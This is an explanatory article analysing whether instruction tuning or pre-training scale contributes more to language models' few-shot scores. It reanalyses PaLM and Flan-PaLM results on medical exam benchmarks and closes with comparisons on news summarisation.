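# Instruction tuning and the few-shot performance of large language models in medicine and other specialist domains

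## Instruction tuning, few-shot prompting and pre-training scale

Instruction tuning further trains a language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants, on many tasks written as instructions with their desired answers. It follows pre-training, the much longer stage in which the model learns to predict the next word of ordinary text. Labelled examples are scarce in medicine and other specialist fields, so researchers often use few-shot prompting, in which they put a handful of worked examples in the model's input and ask it to do the next one. A common claim is that instruction tuning does more than the scale of pre-training to make a model useful in this setting. Much of the evidence comes from *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2022), which tested three sizes of Google's model PaLM and of its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM, on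 medical exam questions.

### Pre-training and the base model

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The probabilities depend on numbers in the model called parameters, or weights. In pre-training, developers run the model over web pages, books, articles and code, and adjust the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Formally, they minimise the sum of −log *p*(next token | all tokens before it) over the corpus.

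This produces a base model, which continues text. The likeliest continuation of a question may be an answer, but it may also be more of the question. According to *RLSR* (2025), a paper on training models to follow instructions, base models often repeat or extend their input. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, note that textbooks sometimes print a wrong answer in order to explain the mistake, so a base model may predict textbook prose well by continuing a multiple-choice question with a wrong option and an explanation of the error. They found such passages in a public pre-training corpus, including a faulty solution to a Bayesian inference problem, and argue that researchers cannot treat a base model's wrong answers as failed attempts at right ones. Their objection seems strongest when nothing in the prompt signals that a correct answer should follow. Several correctly answered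 questions in the prompt provide that signal, which is a good reason to include worked examples when comparing base models.

### Instruction tuning, step by step

For *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) collected 62 existing datasets for tasks such as translation, sentiment analysis and reading comprehension, and sorted them into twelve clusters by type of task. For each dataset, they wrote ten templates by hand to turn raw examples into instructions. For example, a translation pair becomes a request to translate "The dog runs." into French, with "Le chien court." as the desired answer. Up to three of the ten templates reverse the task, for instance by asking for a film review where the original task was to judge one. For classification tasks, they also listed the permitted answers at the end of the instruction.

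They then mixed the datasets, taking at most 30,000 examples from each, and trained a base model of 137 billion parameters for 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens. That is roughly 246 million tokens, about a ten-thousandth of the 2.49 trillion in the model's pre-training corpus. To test whether the model had learnt to follow instructions in general, and not just these tasks, they left one whole cluster out of the tuning and tested on it, using a separately tuned model for each cluster tested.

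The training objective is still next-token prediction, with one change. Each example *i* consists of a prompt *P* and a response *R*, and the loss counts the response tokens only. In the notation of Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{IT} = -\,\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j=1}^{|R_i|}\log p_\theta\left(r_i^{(j)} \mid P_i,\, r_i^{(1)},\dots,r_i^{(j-1)}\right)}{\sum_i |R_i|}$$

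where *r*<sub>i</sub><sup>(j)</sup> is the *j*-th token of the response, |*R*<sub>i</sub>| is the number of tokens in it, and θ stands for the weights. The model reads the prompt, but training does not correct it for predicting the prompt badly. Suppose the response is the single letter "A". If the model gives that letter a probability of 0.25, the loss on it is 1.39; once training has raised the probability to 0.9, the loss is 0.11.

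Not everyone uses this loss. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025), which documents an open multilingual model, describes including the instruction tokens in the loss as an option. Chatterjee and colleagues trained 525 models, from five base models and three tuning datasets, with different weights on prompt and response tokens. The response-only loss never had the highest average score across five benchmarks, and the best weighting beat it by about 6.55% in relative terms. That figure probably overstates the gain, because the best of 35 weightings was selected on the same benchmarks used to measure it. Still, the result means that "instruction tuning" covers a range of training methods, and that the effect measured in one study depends partly on the method used.

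### The supervised stage and RLHF

The training described so far is supervised, meaning that the model learns to reproduce a written response to each prompt. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning as a common first stage, often followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare different answers to the same prompt. Developers usually train a second model to predict those preferences, then use its predictions as a reward to train the language model to give the kind of answer people prefer. A related method, direct preference optimisation, trains the language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without the second model.

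Studies do not always separate supervised instruction tuning from RLHF. Flan-PaLM and the model of Wei and colleagues went through supervised instruction tuning alone. Many released models with "instruct" or "chat" in their names went through both stages; *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), a comparison of writing styles across models, notes that developers often combine them. Either stage may contribute to a gap between such a model and its base version. "Tuned version" here means a model after instruction tuning, with or without RLHF.

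### Zero-shot and few-shot prompts

A zero-shot prompt states the task and gives no worked examples. With a question from MedMCQA, a collection of Indian medical entrance exam questions, it might look like this:

```
Choose the correct option for this question about medicine.

Question: Which drug is a selective COX 2 inhibitor?
Options: (A) Celecoxib (B) Acetaminophen (C) Ketorolac (D) Aspirin
Answer:
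```

The model's task is to continue the text after the last colon, ideally with "(A)". A five-shot prompt puts five answered questions, called exemplars, in front of the same question. For MedMCQA, Singhal and colleagues used exemplars on a gum swelling called epulis, narrowing of the renal artery, a lung lesion typical of tuberculosis, an ulcer of the cornea, and a local anaesthetic. Shortened, the prompt has this form:

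```
Choose the correct option for each question about medicine.

Question: Epulis is?
Options: (A) Benign (B) Malignant (C) Reactive process (D) Precancerous
Answer: (A)

[four more questions, each with its answer]

Question: Which drug is a selective COX 2 inhibitor?
Options: (A) Celecoxib (B) Acetaminophen (C) Ketorolac (D) Aspirin
Answer:
```

Few-shot prompting adds exemplars to the text from which the model computes the probability of an answer. It doesn't change the model's weights θ, so the exemplars have no effect on later prompts that leave them out. Instruction tuning changes θ, and the change persists for every later prompt. The number of exemplars depends on how much text fits in the input, so Singhal and colleagues cut it to three or fewer when each exemplar had to include the abstract of a research article.

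Instruction tuning and few-shot prompting partly overlap, however. Some of the examples Google used to tune Flan-PaLM contained few-shot exemplars, so tuning had already exposed the model to prompts in this format.

### Three parts of pre-training scale

"Scale" can mean the number of parameters, the amount of text, or the amount of computation in pre-training. A common rule of thumb is that pre-training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token of text, so adding parameters or text also increases the computation.

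PaLM comes in three sizes, with 8 billion, 62 billion and 540 billion parameters, each trained for exactly one pass over the same 780 billion tokens. By the rule of thumb, training the smallest took about 4 × 10²² operations and training the largest about 2.5 × 10²⁴, some 68 times as many. Comparing the three sizes therefore varies parameters and computation together but not the training text, so it cannot show the effect of more text, or of more medical text. The same caution applies to any study that reports an effect of "scale" after varying only one or two of its parts.

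### MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA

Most of the medical evidence comes from three multiple-choice tests, which differ in what a model must do and in the score it would get with no medical knowledge.

Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, built MedQA from real and mock questions for medical licensing exams. The English part, which is the one generally used, imitates the US exam and has 1,273 test questions. Of 100 questions the team sampled, 98 described a patient. In one, a 27-year-old man has had pain on urination for three days after unprotected sex on a trip, and his urine contains white blood cells but a culture grows nothing. The options are *Chlamydia trachomatis* (correct), lupus, and the bacteria that cause tuberculosis and syphilis. The team randomly deleted one wrong option per question to leave four, so guessing scores 25%. Always choosing B, the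 most common correct letter, would score 27.1% on the development questions; the team gives no figure for the test questions. Some studies use a version with five options, where guessing scores 20%.

The questions in *MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) are shorter and mostly call for recall of a fact, like the one on COX-2 inhibitors above. Each has four options, so chance is again 25%. Always choosing the most common correct letter would score at least that, but Pal and colleagues do not report how often each letter is correct. They list 6,150 test and 4,183 development questions, and studies do not always make clear which set they used. *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2023), the journal version of the PaLM work, gives a MedMCQA score for the "development-test set". Some questions are also flawed. One that Pal and colleagues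 print, on the drug of choice for American trypanosomiasis, offers amphotericin as three of its four options and counts only the last as correct.

PubMedQA tests reading more than stored medical knowledge, because the evidence is in the prompt. To build it, Jin, Dhingra and colleagues (2019), in *PubMedQA*, took research articles whose titles are questions, removed the conclusion from each abstract, and asked for "yes", "no" or "maybe" based on the rest. One question is whether taking statins before coronary bypass surgery reduces atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, afterwards. In the abstract, 16% of the patients on statins and 33% of the others developed it, and the answer is "yes".

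PubMedQA has 500 test questions, each answered "yes", "no" or "maybe". In the full set of 1,000 labelled questions, 55.2% of the answers are "yes", 33.8% "no" and 11.0% "maybe". Random guessing would score 33.3% on the test questions, while always answering "yes" would score 55.2%. A model that scores 50% therefore beats random guessing but does worse than always answering "yes". A single human annotator who could not see the conclusions agreed with the final labels 78.0% of the time.

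| Test | Questions | Random guessing | Most common answer | 95% margin near a score of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (English, four options) | 1,273 | 25% | 27.1% (development questions) | ±2.7 points |
| MedMCQA | 6,150 test; 4,183 development | 25% | not reported | ±1.2; ±1.5 points |
| PubMedQA | 500 | 33.3% | 55.2% | ±4.4 points |

The last column depends only on the number of questions. On PubMedQA, a difference of two or three points between two models could easily be due to chance.

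### The comparison that would test the claim

Testing the claim requires at least a small and a large base model, pre-trained in the same way, and an instruction-tuned version of each. All four models get the same few-shot prompts. Their scores can be written as follows.

| | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Base | *B*<sub>S</sub> | *B*<sub>L</sub> |
| Tuned | *T*<sub>S</sub> | *T*<sub>L</sub> |

The tuning effect is *T*<sub>S</sub> − *B*<sub>S</sub> at the small size and *T*<sub>L</sub> − *B*<sub>L</sub> at the large one. The scale effect is *B*<sub>L</sub> − *B*<sub>S</sub> without tuning and *T*<sub>L</sub> − *T*<sub>S</sub> with it. The interaction is the difference between the two tuning effects, (*T*<sub>L</sub> − *B*<sub>L</sub>) − (*T*<sub>S</sub> − *B*<sub>S</sub>). If it is zero, tuning adds the same number of points at either size. If it is positive, tuning adds more to the large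 model, or equivalently, scale adds more to a tuned model than to an untuned one.

Calling tuning "the factor" can then mean two things. On the bigger-effect reading, tuning adds more points than scale does. On the precondition reading, a model must be tuned before extra scale affects its scores at all. Three sets of invented scores on a four-option test show how much these readings can differ.

| | *B*<sub>S</sub> | *B*<sub>L</sub> | *T*<sub>S</sub> | *T*<sub>L</sub> | Average tuning effect | Average scale effect | Interaction |
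|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Case 2 | 26 | 28 | 26 | 60 | 16 | 18 | 32 |
| Case 3 | 26 | 55 | 32 | 62 | 6.5 | 29.5 | 1 |

In case 1, tuning has a larger effect than scale, but it is not a precondition for gains from scale, because the base model improves with size as much as the tuned one. In case 2, tuning is a precondition, because scale improves the tuned model a great deal and the base model hardly at all, but the average effect of scale is slightly larger than that of tuning. Case 3 does not support either the claim that tuning has the larger effect or the claim that it is a precondition.

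The bigger-effect reading also has a simple test. The average tuning effect minus the average scale effect equals *T*<sub>S</sub> − *B*<sub>L</sub>, so tuning has the bigger average effect exactly when the small tuned model outscores the large base model. The result therefore depends heavily on which model sizes a study includes. A tuned model of 8 billion parameters might beat a base model of 62 billion but lose to one of 540 billion, which would reverse the result even though the tuning was the same. The precondition reading depends less on the choice of sizes, but it can be wrong for another reason. Scores cannot fall much below chance, so two base models near 25% may differ in knowledge even if their scores are similar.

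Singhal and colleagues report separate ablations (experiments that vary one ingredient at a time) for instruction tuning and model size, and find that both raise scores. Neither ablation alone shows whether the effect of tuning depends on model size, which has to be worked out from the individual scores.

Even a comparison of four well-chosen models is not perfectly controlled. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) calls a direct comparison of base and tuned models unfair, because the base model sees a few examples of a task in its prompt while the tuned model has trained on far more data, often from closely related tasks. The measured effect of tuning therefore includes the benefit of training on similar tasks. Leaving whole clusters of tasks out of the tuning, as Wei and colleagues did, reduces this problem.

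Base models may also have seen instruction data before tuning. Developers may have trained recent ones on text that other language models wrote, and some add instructions to pre-training on purpose. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two models that finished pre-training from the same partly trained model, one on natural text alone and the other with 7% instruction data mixed in. The second scored about 7 points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, several of them medical. Both would ordinarily count as base models. If *B*<sub>S</sub> and *B*<sub>L</sub> are scores from models like the second, they already include part of the benefit of instructions, and the measured tuning effect will probably be too small.

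## The PaLM experiment: medical questions with and without tuning at three sizes

Singhal and colleagues posted their preprint in December 2022 and published the paper in *Nature* in July 2023. The models are long out of date, but few medical studies come so close to the comparison needed to test the claim. The study gave the same few-shot prompts to three sizes of one base model and to a tuned version of each. On the two exams that mostly test medical knowledge, scale had a far larger effect than tuning. On PubMedQA, tuning had the larger effect, but the base models' scores there suggest that they had trouble choosing among "yes", "no" and "maybe", regardless of how well they understood the research.

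### What the experiment varied

The collection of datasets used to tune Flan-PaLM was not aimed at medicine. According to Singhal and colleagues, each example starts with instructions, exemplars or both, and some also include written-out reasoning. Flan-PaLM beat PaLM by an average of 9.4% across the general tests in the paper that introduced the tuned model.

*The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) gives more detail on the training data, which had 1,836 tasks and about 15 million examples. The few-shot prompts in the data had two, three or five exemplars, much like the three or five that Singhal and colleagues used in testing. When Longpre and colleagues left few-shot prompts out of the tuning data for a different, 3-billion-parameter model, its few-shot score on MMLU fell from 52.4% to 38.7%, while its zero-shot score fell only from 50.3% to 47.3%. The effect of tuning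 on few-shot scores can therefore depend heavily on whether the tuning data included few-shot prompts.

The scale side of the experiment is simpler: the three sizes differ in parameters and computation but not in training text.

A panel of clinicians helped choose the exemplars, five each for MedQA and MedMCQA and three for PubMedQA. The prompts begin with the words "multiple choice questions (with answers) about medical knowledge", which also signal to a base model that correct answers should follow.

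### The scores

The preprint reports these accuracies, in per cent, for PaLM (base) and Flan-PaLM (tuned):

| Test | Base, 8B | Tuned, 8B | Base, 62B | Tuned, 62B | Base, 540B | Tuned, 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (four options, 5-shot) | 25.7 | 35.4 | 40.9 | 46.1 | 58.9 | 60.3 |
| MedMCQA (5-shot) | 26.7 | 34.5 | 43.4 | 46.2 | 54.5 | 56.5 |
| PubMedQA (3-shot) | 34.0 | 67.6 | 57.8 | 77.2 | 55.0 | 79.0 |

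The tuned version scored higher in all nine comparisons, as Singhal and colleagues point out. They also say that going from 8 billion to 540 billion parameters roughly doubled performance in both PaLM and Flan-PaLM. That is right for PaLM on MedQA (2.3 times) and MedMCQA (2.0 times), but it overstates the improvement in Flan-PaLM, whose scores rose by factors of 1.7 on MedQA, 1.6 on MedMCQA and 1.2 on PubMedQA.

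Taking the smallest and largest models as the "small" and "large" of the four-model comparison gives the following effects, in percentage points.

| | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning effect at 8B | 9.7 | 7.8 | 33.6 |
| Tuning effect at 62B | 5.2 | 2.8 | 19.4 |
| Tuning effect at 540B | 1.4 | 2.0 | 24.0 |
| Scale effect (8B to 540B), base | 33.2 | 27.8 | 21.0 |
| Scale effect (8B to 540B), tuned | 24.9 | 22.0 | 11.4 |
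| Average tuning effect (8B and 540B) | 5.6 | 4.9 | 28.8 |
| Average scale effect | 29.1 | 24.9 | 16.2 |
| Interaction | −8.3 | −5.8 | −9.6 |

On MedQA and MedMCQA, scale added about five times as many points as tuning. The tuned 8B model scored 23.5 points below the largest base model on MedQA and 20.0 points below it on MedMCQA. On both exams, every base model outscored the smaller tuned models. The smallest gap was on MedQA, where the tuned 8B model scored 35.4% and the base 62B model scored 40.9%.

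With a smaller gap in size, though, a tuned model could outscore a larger base model. If the base model's MedQA score rises linearly with the logarithm of its parameter count between the sizes tested, the tuned 8B model's 35.4% matches a base model of about 30 billion parameters, and the tuned 62B model's 46.1% matches one of about 116 billion. Tuning was therefore worth a 3.7-fold increase in parameters at 8B and a 1.9-fold increase at 62B, although this is a rough estimate from three points per curve. Tuning usually takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in pre-training, so it is well worth doing for someone who can only run an 8B model, even though it is a poor substitute for a model 68 times as large.

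Instruction tuning was not a precondition for gains from scale on either exam. Without it, PaLM gained 33.2 points on MedQA and 27.8 on MedMCQA between 8B and 540B parameters. Scale added less to the tuned models, so the interactions are negative. Tuning helped the larger models less, and not merely because they had fewer errors left to fix. On MedQA, it removed 13% of the 8B model's errors, 9% of the 62B model's and 3% of the 540B model's.

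The smallest base model scored 25.7% on MedQA, hardly better than guessing, but it may have contained more medical knowledge than its score reflects. If so, the 9.7-point gain from tuning and the 33.2-point gain from scale both came partly from getting that existing knowledge into the answers.

### Which gains could be chance

Each score comes from a limited set of questions, and another set of the same kind would give a slightly different one. For a score *p* on *n* questions, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For the difference between two scores on *n* questions each, treating them as independent, it is

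$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

For the 540B models on MedQA, the standard error of the gain from tuning is √((0.589 × 0.411 + 0.603 × 0.397)/1273), or 1.9 points. The gain was 1.4 points. As a rule of thumb, chance is an unlikely explanation only if a gain is at least about twice its standard error.

| Test and size | Gain from tuning | Standard error | Gain ÷ standard error |
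|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, 8B | 9.7 | 1.8 | 5.3 |
| MedQA, 62B | 5.2 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| MedQA, 540B | 1.4 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| MedMCQA, 8B | 7.8 | 1.0 | 7.8 |
| MedMCQA, 62B | 2.8 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| MedMCQA, 540B | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| PubMedQA, 8B | 33.6 | 3.0 | 11.3 |
| PubMedQA, 62B | 19.4 | 2.9 | 6.7 |
| PubMedQA, 540B | 24.0 | 2.9 | 8.3 |

The MedMCQA rows assume 4,183 questions, the size of the development set, because Singhal and colleagues say in their text that the score is for that set. Their dataset summary instead lists about 6,100 test questions. Using that number raises the last MedMCQA ratio from 1.8 to 2.2, so whether the gain passes the usual threshold depends on which set they used.

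These standard errors are probably somewhat too large, since both models answered the same questions and tend to miss the same ones. On MedQA, the tuned 540B model got about 18 more questions right than the base model. That difference would be significant at the 5% level if the two models differed in correctness on fewer than about 84 of the 1,273 questions, for example if tuning corrected 50 answers and made 32 wrong. The number of answers that changed can't be calculated from the overall scores. The standard errors also leave out other sources of variation, such as the choice of exemplars, which could easily move a score by a point or two.

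### Six medical topics from MMLU

The preprint also compares the two 540B models on six topics from MMLU. Longpre and colleagues list MMLU as held out of the Flan tuning data, so it is a useful check on whether the tuning helps with unfamiliar exams. The last column gives the percentages as numbers of questions.

| Topic | Questions | PaLM 540B | Flan-PaLM 540B | Extra correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
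| Clinical knowledge | 265 | 76.2 | 77.0 | 2 |
| Medical genetics | 100 | 68.0 | 70.0 | 2 |
| Anatomy | 135 | 63.7 | 65.2 | 2 |
| Professional medicine | 272 | 75.0 | 83.8 | 24 |
| College biology | 144 | 87.5 | 87.5 | 0 |
| College medicine | 173 | 68.2 | 69.9 | 3 |

Across all 1,089 questions, accuracy rose from 73.8% to 76.9%. Professional medicine accounted for 24 of the 33 extra correct answers, and accuracy on the other five topics combined rose by 1.1 points. The professional medicine gain is 2.6 standard errors, but it is the largest of six results, so it is weaker evidence than the same gain would be in a single planned test. The gain also depends on the prompt. When the exemplars included written reasoning, Flan-PaLM scored 76.5% on this topic, close to PaLM's 75.0% without written reasoning.

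Pooling MedQA, MedMCQA and these topics gives a better estimate of tuning's effect on the largest model, at 540B parameters, than any one of them does. Tuning added about 135 correct answers on 6,545 questions, or 2.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.8. So it probably did improve the model's exam results, but the gain was small.

### Why PubMedQA looks so different

On PubMedQA, the tuned 8B model beat the base 540B model by 12.6 points. This may be weaker evidence than it looks that tuning matters more than scale, because the base models' scores are odd. Between 62 billion and 540 billion parameters, PaLM improved by 18.0 points on MedQA, but its PubMedQA score went from 57.8% to 55.0%. The drop could be due to chance (its standard error is 3.1 points), but the lack of improvement needs explaining, especially since PubMedQA puts the evidence in the prompt.

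PaLM 540B got 275 of the 500 test questions right, one fewer than it would have by always answering "yes". The 8B model scored 34.0%, close to what always answering "no" would score, judging by the full set, where 33.8% of the labels are "no".

The exemplars may have contributed to this. In the PubMedQA prompt printed in the preprint, all three exemplars have the answer "(B)", meaning "no". A model that always copied that answer would score about 34%, close to PaLM 8B's score. The MedQA and MedMCQA prompts each contain three different answer letters, so they are less likely to encourage copying.

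Copying can't be the whole explanation, because the 62B and 540B models scored far above 34%. They may have answered "yes" nearly every time, but their accuracy alone doesn't prove it. If the test questions have the same mix of labels as the full set, a model that overused "no" could also score 55%, by getting every "no" question right, 38% of the "yes" questions and none of the "maybe" questions. Counting each model's answers by label would show whether it overused either label. Macro-F1, which gives the three labels equal weight, would also help, because Jin and colleagues found that always answering "yes" scores only 23.7% on it, despite 55.2% accuracy.

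The labels also follow conventions that a reader couldn't guess from the words. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that, strictly speaking, "maybe" would fit most research questions. They therefore used "yes" when a study's results pointed that way, even if the effect would not hold for every patient, and "no" when a treated group did not differ significantly from its control group. They kept "maybe" for results that held only under some conditions or for only some of several treatments. A model can't learn these distinctions from three exemplars that all end in "no". The "no" in the exemplar on cervical smears is also debatable, because the question is whether follow-up recommendations influence adherence, and the abstract reports that up to three reminders substantially improved attendance.

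An older result is consistent with this. Jin and colleagues trained BioBERT, a much smaller model pre-trained on biomedical articles, to answer PubMedQA. With only 450 labelled examples in each training run, it reached 57.0%, hardly better than always answering "yes". When they first trained it on about 200,000 questions generated automatically from article titles and labelled "yes" or "no" by a simple grammatical rule, it reached 66.9%. They concluded that training on similarly formatted questions can partly make up for a shortage of labelled ones. BioBERT had already been trained on a great deal of biomedical text, but it seems to have lacked practice at using an abstract to answer a question.

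According to Longpre and colleagues, Flan-PaLM was tuned on similar tasks, including BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, and several datasets for judging whether a text supports a statement. It could also have reached its 79.0% on PubMedQA without being good at identifying "maybe" answers. If 11% of the test answers are "maybe", a model that never chose it could still score up to 89%. Most of the 24-point gain could therefore come from separating "yes" from "no".

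So the most likely explanation is that tuning taught the models how to use the answer labels, and that PaLM could read the abstracts better than its scores suggest. That would still help anyone using the model. But the higher scores after tuning are weak evidence that tuning contributes more than scale to medical understanding, because a base model's score near 55% is a poor measure of what it understood.

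PubMedQA is also poorly suited to comparing the two largest models. Flan-PaLM scored 77.2% at 62 billion parameters and 79.0% at 540 billion, on either side of the human annotator's 78.0%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that this may be close to the highest score the test allows. If so, the larger model had little room to improve on the smaller one.

### Whether the tuning data contained PubMedQA

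More seriously, Flan-PaLM may have been trained on PubMedQA itself. Its gain would then partly reflect that training, and would not show that instruction tuning transfers to an unseen medical task.

The best evidence against this comes from Longpre and colleagues, who helped build the tuning collection. They tested whether a Flan-tuned model is a better starting point for further training on a single task, and they list PubMedQA among the datasets held out for this test.

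This may not rule out overlap completely, because much of the collection came from elsewhere. By the developers' count, it includes 1,556 of the 1,613 tasks in *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022), an earlier public collection assembled by 88 contributors. Contributors could build tasks from existing public datasets, and medicine is one of the subject areas covered. One dataset could also produce several tasks, such as answering a question and writing one. In their own experiments, Wang and colleagues therefore removed any training task that shared a source dataset with a test task. The developers of the later collection labelled the datasets they meant to exclude as held out, but a contributed task made from PubMedQA could still have been included under another name.

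If it did, the effect depends on which questions it used. The automatically labelled questions would have given Flan-PaLM practice with the format and the labelling conventions, while the 1,000 expert-labelled questions could have included some of the test questions and their answers. We can't tell either case from real transfer by the published score alone. The 24-point gain shouldn't count as established transfer to a new medical task until someone repeats the experiment with a tuning set known to exclude every PubMedQA task.

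*SEMA-RAG* (2026), which describes a system that searches for medical evidence before answering, uses a similar test, a version of PubMedQA with the abstract removed. Running PaLM and Flan-PaLM with and without the abstract would help here, because a model that relies on the abstract should lose accuracy without it, while one that always answers "yes" should not.

### Memorised test questions

PaLM's pre-training data may also have included the exam questions. A larger model might memorise more of them, which could inflate the effect of scale, the main result on MedQA and MedMCQA.

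In the preprint, Singhal and colleagues addressed this indirectly. The original PaLM paper had divided some test sets into questions that appeared in the pre-training text and those that did not, and the gap between the 8B and 540B models was similar on both. This result is reassuring about PaLM in general but isn't direct evidence about medical exams.

For the journal version, Singhal and colleagues also compared their multiple-choice questions with PaLM's training corpus and found "minimal overlap". They concluded that memorisation alone doesn't explain the gains from scale. This seems right, given that PaLM's MedQA score more than doubled. But a search for matching text can miss reworded questions, so it can't exclude a small effect from memorisation. The check also covered only the training corpus, so it doesn't resolve the doubt about PubMedQA in the tuning data.

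The base PaLM 540B model scored only 55.0% on PubMedQA, which is evidence that memorisation did not help it much. The questions omit each abstract's conclusion, which usually reveals the answer. A human annotator who could see the conclusions agreed with 90.4% of the labels. If the model had memorised many of these conclusions and could use them, it should have scored much higher.

### Reasoning prompts and the 67.6% headline

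The study's best-known result is Flan-PaLM's 67.6% on MedQA. This score doesn't appear in the comparison of base and tuned models, and it comes from a different way of prompting that combines chain-of-thought with self-consistency. In chain-of-thought prompting, each exemplar includes a written explanation before its answer, and the model writes one too. Self-consistency repeats this several times, here 11, with some randomness in the choice of words, and takes the most common final answer.

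| Flan-PaLM 540B | Few-shot | Chain-of-thought | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 60.3 | 60.3 | 67.6 |
| MedMCQA | 56.5 | 53.6 | 57.6 |
| PubMedQA | 79.0 | 77.2 | 75.2 |

Chain-of-thought prompting on its own didn't help on any of the three tests. Singhal and colleagues suggest this is because many lines of reasoning can lead to an answer, and a single sample may not follow the best one. Taking a vote among several sampled answers added 7.3 points on MedQA and 1.1 on MedMCQA, but lowered the PubMedQA score by 3.8. Randomness in the sampling doesn't explain the MedQA gain, since four repeat runs gave nearly the same result (a variance of 0.078). The headline scores of 67.6%, 57.6% and 79.0% come from whichever of the three methods did best on each test, so they slightly overstate performance.

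The preprint doesn't report matching self-consistency scores for PaLM, so the gap between Flan-PaLM's 67.6% and PaLM's 58.9% can't be attributed to tuning alone. Most of the gain came from the prompting method. Flan-PaLM may benefit more from self-consistency than PaLM would, because its training included written reasoning, but confirming this would need a separate test.

The headline result is also 17.3 points higher than the previous best MedQA score. That score, 50.3%, came from PubMedGPT, a model with 2.7 billion parameters trained only on biomedical abstracts and papers. PaLM 540B already led PubMedGPT by 8.6 points with few-shot prompts and no instruction tuning. Instruction tuning added 1.4 points, and self-consistency added the other 7.3.

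## Controlled comparisons outside medicine

In the PaLM experiment, instruction tuning helped the smallest model most, and on the two knowledge exams it improved scores much less than increasing model size did. Studies of general language tasks, news, law and science only partly repeat this pattern. Their results depend heavily on whether the prompts contained worked examples, how closely the tuning tasks resembled the test, and which model sizes the researchers compared.

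### Tuning that made small models worse

In 2021, Wei and colleagues compared models with and without instruction tuning at five sizes: 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters. They tuned on about 40 tasks in seven clusters, then tested zero-shot on three clusters left out of the tuning: judging whether one sentence follows from another, answering factual questions from memory, and commonsense reasoning. Tuning substantially raised the average score of the two largest models but lowered it for models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

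The interaction is therefore positive, whereas in the PaLM experiment it was negative on all three tests. Even so, scale had a larger average effect than tuning across the full range of sizes if the 137B base model outperformed the tuned 422M model. It must have, unless base models got worse with size, because the tuned 422M model did worse than its own base version.

Wei and colleagues suggest that learning 40 tasks may use up a small model's whole capacity, while a larger model has enough left over to learn to follow instructions in general. The PaLM results are hard to reconcile with this explanation. If 40 tasks can use up an 8B model's capacity, 1,836 should do at least as much harm, but the 8B Flan-PaLM model was tuned on 1,836 tasks and still improved on all three medical tests.

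Several other differences could explain the contrast. The PaLM prompts contained exemplars, and so did some of Flan-PaLM's tuning data. Flan-PaLM was also tuned on tasks similar in form to the medical tests, whereas Wei and colleagues excluded from tuning every task of the type they were testing. The range of tuning tasks may matter too. When Wei and colleagues increased the number of tuning clusters from one to seven in a separate experiment, the average score on the held-out clusters rose with nearly every addition and showed no sign of levelling off.

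The starting scores also differed. The 8B PaLM base model scored within two points of random guessing on all three medical tests, so tuning could hardly have made it worse. Many commonsense tasks ask a model to finish a sentence or a story, which resembles pre-training, so a small base model may have started further above chance on them and had more room to fall. Tuning does little for such tasks even in a large model. The tuned 137B model beat its base version on only three of seven commonsense and pronoun-resolution tasks.

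The two studies differ in all these ways, so comparing them can't isolate the cause. They show that tuning can hurt an 8B model on unfamiliar kinds of task, but doesn't always.

### News summaries with and without examples

The best-known statement that tuning matters more than size comes from *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, in which Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) concluded that "instruction tuning, and not model size, is the key" to zero-shot summarisation. They tested ten models from five developers on 100 articles from each of two datasets, CNN/DM (CNN and Daily Mail articles) and XSUM (BBC articles). Three paid raters scored each summary's coherence and relevance from 1 to 5 and judged whether it was faithful to the article.

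All ten models received prompts with five exemplars. Only six, all from OpenAI, also received zero-shot prompts. Three of these were different sizes of the base model GPT-3, and the other three were tuned models of apparently matching size. The six models' average relevance ratings on CNN/DM were as follows.

| Prompt | Base, 350M | Tuned, 350M | Base, 6.7B | Tuned, 6.7B | Base, 175B | Tuned, 175B |
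|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 1.84 | 4.26 | 1.93 | 4.59 | 3.50 | 4.60 |
| Five-shot | 3.85 | 4.07 | 4.17 | 4.43 | 4.34 | 4.49 |

Zero-shot, the tuned 350M model scored 4.26, while the 175B base model, with 500 times as many parameters, scored 3.50. With five exemplars, the base model scored higher, 4.34 to 4.07, and also beat the tuned model on coherence and faithfulness, and on all three measures on XSUM.

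Taking 350M and 175B as the small and large sizes, the effects on relevance are:

| Prompt | Average tuning effect | Average scale effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 1.76 | 1.00 | −1.32 |
| Five-shot | 0.19 | 0.46 | −0.07 |

With the same models and articles, the study supports the reading that tuning has a bigger effect for zero-shot use but contradicts it for few-shot use. Exemplars gave the base models most of the improvement that tuning had given. They raised the 350M base model's rating by 2.01 points, compared with 2.42 from tuning.

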